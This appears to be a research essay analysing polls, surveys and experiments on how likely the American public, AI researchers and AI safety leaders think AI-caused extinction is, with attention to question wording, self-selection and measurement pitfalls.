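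Politico's poll began within days, on 13 September, and CBS News, the Economist, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac all published polls within a month. Most of them can't show whether the warnings caused their alarming results, because they asked their questions for the first time and have no earlier answers to compare. In Politico's poll, 17% thought destruction almost certain, but that share might have been 10% in August, or 20%.

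Using another pollster's earlier result as the "before" figure doesn't solve the problem. For example, the gap between YouGov's spring result on extinction and Quinnipiac's September result could come entirely from differences in the questions they asked.

The few questions with some kind of earlier reading give a mixed picture:

- Liberals' concern about extinction was 19 points higher in September than in 2023. If about a quarter of adults are liberals and nobody else changed, that would add about five points to the national figure.
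- YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a poll from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.
- At 64%, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), the share saying AI was developing too fast in late September was almost the same as in Pew's February survey. These are different pollsters, but there is no sign of a surge.
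- Computers and technology came up no more often in answers to Gallup's open question in September than they had in April.

Not all of the change among liberals can have come in the autumn, because Pew had already found them much more uneasy about AI in June. The September arguments may have widened an existing divide. When a president dismisses a danger and the opposing party takes it up, voters often follow their own side, which would raise concern among liberals and hold it down among conservatives. YouGov found this pattern, but its results don't show how much of the rise came before September.

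Pollsters are also most likely to ask about extinction when it is in the news, so their results come disproportionately from moments of alarm. YouGov's 2023 baseline, for example, comes from a poll taken days after the open letter calling for a pause. The 36% from late 2024 may be closer to what people say when the topic is out of the news.

Answers given at such moments may not last. In YouGov's first survey of April 2023, 69% supported a six-month pause in some AI development, and about a week later 61% did. Only about a third of the second survey's 1,000 respondents were asked the question with the same wording, and the questions before it were different, so the fall may not be real. Concern about extinction stayed at 46% over the same week.

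### What arguments do to people's estimates

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers decide what information each participant gets. Results so far suggest that a single argument or news story changes few people's minds about how likely catastrophe is.

In 2024, AI Impacts asked roughly 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round, how likely very advanced AI would be to cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each participant then read one of eleven short arguments and answered again. In the main round, 65% gave the same answer, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If that whole rise had come from people raising their estimates from 25% to 60%, with nobody else changing theirs, fewer than 4% of readers would have entered the high-probability group.

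Much of the movement was probably noise. People who answered with a slider moved more in both directions, most likely because it is hard to set a slider to the same position twice. One of the eleven arguments, included as a control, was only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising estimates of doom, as a control should be, but participants rated it the third most compelling. People can evidently find an argument compelling without treating it as a reason to expect catastrophe.

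In an early round that also listed counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. People usually hear counterarguments in public debate too, so the small rise in the main round may overstate how much that debate raises estimates.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about problems such as bias and false information. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, headlines about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which remained much higher. Fear of extinction can therefore grow alongside everyday pessimism without replacing it. The experiments measured concern just after participants read the headlines, so they don't show whether there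 was any lasting change in how likely people thought catastrophe was.

The largest shift comes from the Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI threatens extinction, then answered counterarguments from the moderator, Greg Kestin, and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and Kestin co-wrote, matched 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Their mean estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third raised their estimate, 7% lowered it and 61% didn't change it.

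| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, but this is weak evidence that the public, most of whom are also newcomers, would move a great deal. The 60% is nine people, all of whom had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and were already open to its argument. Before the talk, attendees with little knowledge of the subject gave estimates about as high as the other attendees' estimates, whereas the general public's mean in 2023 was 26%.

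The audience was unusual even compared with Harvard students. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. The audience was mostly older people from outside the university, and was polled two years later, but self-selection surely explains much of the gap.

The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and no later survey to check whether the change lasted. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left because they were unimpressed, the matched results exaggerate the effect.

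A higher mean also doesn't show how many people crossed the 50% threshold. Respondents chose from ranges, and one of these, 40% to 60%, spans the threshold, so the high-probability group can't be counted exactly. The share choosing that range or a higher one rose from 57% to 65%, an increase of about seven people.

### Three changes that can look the same

The share of people concerned about extinction rose by nine points between late 2024 and spring 2026. Nine people in every hundred might have raised their estimate of the risk from 20% to 60%, and so joined the group that considers extinction likely. Or they might still think the chance is 5% but find it more frightening after vivid news coverage. Or AI may simply be more prominent, so people who were always uneasy about it now have the danger in mind when a pollster asks. YouGov's question alone can't distinguish these explanations.

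| Change | Share giving more than 50% | Share very worried | Share naming AI unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people enter the high-probability group | Rises | Probably rises | May not change |
| The same people become more worried | No change | Rises | May rise |
| AI becomes more salient | No change | May rise | Rises |

There is already some evidence that AI can come to mind more readily as a cause of extinction without people becoming more worried about it. The share of Americans naming AI in the Existential Risk Observatory's open-ended surveys doubled between April 2023 and December 2025, but concern in YouGov's surveys was no higher in spring 2026 than in April 2023.

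To find out whether more people now think catastrophe is likely, a pollster could repeat Rethink Priorities' June 2023 question with the same wording and the same kind of sample. If about a fifth of adults gave a probability above 50% in 2023, two surveys of 2,400 people each could detect a change of a little over two points. Repeating the poll that Jain discussed, which The Argument ran just before the summer's events, would help to distinguish believing in the danger from treating it as a priority. If more voters now call extinction likely but no more rank AI among their top two issues, the new believers are not making it a priority.

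Interviewing the same people again would also show who had changed their minds. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center finished its second round of interviews on 19 July, before the September warnings. Neither series includes a question about the probability of extinction, so adding one would at first only set a baseline, but repeating it could reveal turnover that the totals hide. If 6% of people put the probability above 50% in each round, but half of the first group had since lowered their estimates to 50% or below and others had replaced them, only 3% would have held the belief both times.

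## Do AI researchers show the same pattern?

AI researchers broadly show the same pattern. They view AI far more favourably than the public does, but the share who seem to fear catastrophe again depends on the question. In one large survey, nearly half gave at least a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. In another, only 3% named existential risk (the danger of extinction or permanent ruin) as their biggest worry about AI.

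### Asking for a probability

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports their answers to two kinds of question about catastrophe. For the first, participants had to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the second, they estimated the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This question had three versions, and each participant saw one at random.

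| Question | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, as one of five | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances, no date | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Extinction or similar because humans can't control AI, no date | 10% | 51% |

Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the answers in the last row should have been lower than those for the other undated question, but they were higher. The gap between 47% and 51% is small enough that it could be chance, since different people answered each version. The medians look further apart because people choose round numbers. When slightly fewer than half of the answers are 10% or more, the median drops to the next popular answer, 5%. Comparing only the medians could therefore give the impression that the risk had doubled,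 when the answers of about four people in a hundred account for the difference.

The answers to the five-outcome question also limit how many researchers could be in the high-probability group. The mean answer was 9%, with 38% of respondents answering at least 10% and another 20% answering at least 5% but less than 10%.

Answers from 5% to just under 10%: at least 0.20 × 5 = 1.0 points of the mean

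Answers of 10% or more: at least 0.38 × 10 = 3.8 points

Left over: 9 − 4.8 = 4.2 points

Largest share that could have said 50% or more: 4.2 / (50 − 10) = 10.5%

So at most about one in ten researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was at least as likely as not. The share could be larger for the question about AI advances that set no date, where the mean answer was 16.2%. Fitting a smooth curve to that mean and a median of 5%, as was done earlier for the public, puts about 11% of researchers above 50%. The same method put 21% of American adults above 50% in June 2023, even though their question left out disempowerment and stopped at 2100.

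The median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its blog still listed no results from it in May 2026.

### Asking for the biggest worry

Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) surveyed researchers who had recently published AI papers and kept 4,260 responses for analysis. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The team sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, placing some in two or three.

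Researchers were most often worried about malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%, or about 126 people, compared with 5.1% who were worried about hype.

The 3.4% is a narrow count that excludes another 4.0% who worried about alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people intend and whether people can stop them if they don't. Adding the categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment would bring the total to 12% at most. Karanam, the survey's main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure is incomplete, partly because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

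### Why the same researcher can give both answers

A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10% but worry more about fake videos, because they are certain that these are already misleading voters. AI Impacts' participants answered similarly when asked how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For false information, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme", the highest share for any scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh by extreme concern.

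If UCL's respondents had given the same probabilities as AI Impacts' did, 47% would have answered at least 10%. Even if everyone who named existential risk or control was in that group, they would make up only about a sixth of it (7.4/47). The public shows a similar gap between belief and priority, although catastrophe was easier to name here because the question covered only worries about AI, not other issues such as the cost of living.

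O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. Their question about worries can't support this conclusion, because it doesn't measure how likely respondents think any outcome is. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 20% but worried more about something already happening, existential risk would score zero. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed.

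Researchers' worries vary with that belief. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment and 2% named hype. Among those who didn't, the figures were 1% and 10%. This resembles the split between people who fear AI's power and pessimists who think it is overhyped, but very few researchers put existential risk first, even among those who thought AGI inevitable.

### Leading questions and false precision

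Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read AI Impacts' questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions are written from the viewpoint of people who fear existential risk. He argues that if a question assumes machines will outperform people at everything, almost any answer can be made to sound alarming. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

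The assumption about future machines probably didn't inflate the answers. The mean was 9% on the five-outcome question, which included the assumption, and 16.2% on the undated question, which didn't. The five-outcome question may have drawn lower answers because dividing 100% among good and bad outcomes reminded people of the good ones.

Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer because Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it isn't clear which outcomes researchers had in mind. Some wrote about disasters other than extinction, so the answers don't fully support headlines about a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

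O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking experts for forecasts hides how varied and uncertain their views are. An answer of "5%" may also not mean anything like one in twenty, since college graduates gave far lower figures when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events. Grace replies that researchers who meant one in a million would have typed 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that such confusion wouldn't explain the many answers of 10% or more. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher figures than others, which makes it unlikely that most answers are large overstatements.

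### Who chose to answer

Most of the researchers who received an invitation answered neither survey.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Started the survey | 15% | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 14% | 5.3% |
| Payment | $50 | None |

The two teams give different response rates for UCL's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, while AI Impacts reports 4%, which matches the 4,260 responses that UCL analysed. UCL excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys because the respondents had not ticked a consent box. AI Impacts' own survey had a higher response rate than UCL's by any of these counts.

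AI Impacts also did more to avoid attracting only worried people. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Only 10.3% of participants had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and participants who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median of 5%. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, suggested that junior researchers might be more likely to reply, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of an extremely bad outcome.

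Sceptics like Dietterich may still have chosen not to respond. If researchers who didn't respond were only half as likely as those who did to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, the share among everyone invited would be about 22% instead of 38%, still a substantial minority.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field looked for the beliefs behind these disagreements. Some experts, as mentioned earlier, saw AI as a controllable tool and doubted catastrophic risks, while others saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent. The latter tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These patterns come from correlations between answers, so individual experts may not fit either group.

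Many experts didn't fit neatly into either group. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone can reasonably think that a danger is real and that others exaggerate it, and either answer alone would misrepresent that view.

Field also asked how well the experts knew some basic ideas in AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another was scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts familiar with it, 15% thought people could always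 turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the evidence for this is weak. The strongest correlation between knowing an AI safety concept and holding one of the key beliefs was −0.30, so familiarity with any one concept accounts for at most about 9% of the variation in any of those beliefs. The beliefs could also affect familiarity, since people who already fear catastrophe have more reason to read about it. Giving the experts a short text about AI risk changed their views only slightly, if at all.

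His sample was small and included few safety researchers, and only about 10% of the people he emailed responded. Some answers may also be out of date. In the survey, published in January 2025, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

### Who gives the high estimates

High estimates are much more common among people who work on existential risk. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on the subject asked attendees for the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 leaders and thinkers in the field who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25%, five times the median among AI researchers in general. The table also includes results from a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues cite.

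| Group | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | – |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% | 16.2% |
| American adults, 2023 | Extinction by 2100 | 15% | 26% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | 34% |
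| Audience at a Harvard book talk, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development is unimpeded | 50% | 50.5% |

The Harvard organisers adapted their question from AI Impacts' survey, but their audience's median answer before the talk was ten times that of the researchers. Besides the self-selection already discussed, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes part of the gap to more than two years of progress in AI.

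Selection can produce a gap of this size without anyone changing their mind. Suppose there are 10,000 researchers, and each one's chance of moving into safety work is proportional to how likely they think catastrophe is.

| Estimate of catastrophe | Researchers | Chance of moving into safety work | People in safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |
| 15% | 4,000 | 1.5% | 60 |
| 2% | 5,000 | 0.2% | 10 |

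The average estimate among all 10,000 researchers is 13%, but among the 130 who move into safety work it is about 35%. Organisers of a summit on existential risk then narrow the group further by inviting people who already take the subject seriously. Because of this selection, the average among those who attend doesn't represent the views of AI researchers in general. The high estimates could still be right, since people who study a danger full-time may learn things that others miss.

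Even among these leaders, at most about a quarter think catastrophe is more likely than not, since a quarter of the answers were 50% or higher. Most of them therefore work on preventing a catastrophe that they think probably won't happen. Counting everyone who acts on the danger would greatly overstate how many people think catastrophe is more likely than not.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems at Anthropic, wrote that he and others "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. That figure alone doesn't place him in the high-probability group, and it is less unusual than his short time frame. In 2023, nearly half of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave at least 10% when the question set no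 date.

### Researchers compared with the public

Researchers differ from the public most in how much good they expect from AI. In UCL's survey, 87% of researchers thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. 9% of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. Part of the gap is due to more of the public giving neither answer. Among people who gave one, 91% of researchers and 67% of the public thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks.

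AI researchers and the British public largely agreed about harms. Given a list of ways AI could negatively affect people's lives, both groups put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime in their top three. But 36% of the British public didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with less than 1% of researchers. The comparison is rough because UCL surveyed researchers around the world, although its British respondents didn't differ much from the others.

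The public is gloomier about AI than researchers are, and Americans also gave higher probabilities of extinction, so comparing the two groups doesn't show that sentiment and estimates of catastrophe are unrelated. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts gave smaller disasters much higher probabilities than the public did.

Differences among researchers are better evidence that a person can hold one attitude without the other. In AI Impacts' survey, 68% thought good outcomes from highly advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. That 48% amounts to about a third of all researchers surveyed (0.68 × 0.48) and more than half of everyone who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In UCL's survey, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than others to worry about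 existential risk or alignment, but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

Both large surveys predate the events of 2026, but a small survey from October of that year shows a similar mixture. The technology publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good, while 29.1% expected it to be bad, including 9.7% who expected it to be extremely bad. It also reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. With so few respondents, each figure could be off by nearly ten points, and a "major risk" does not necessarily mean extinction.
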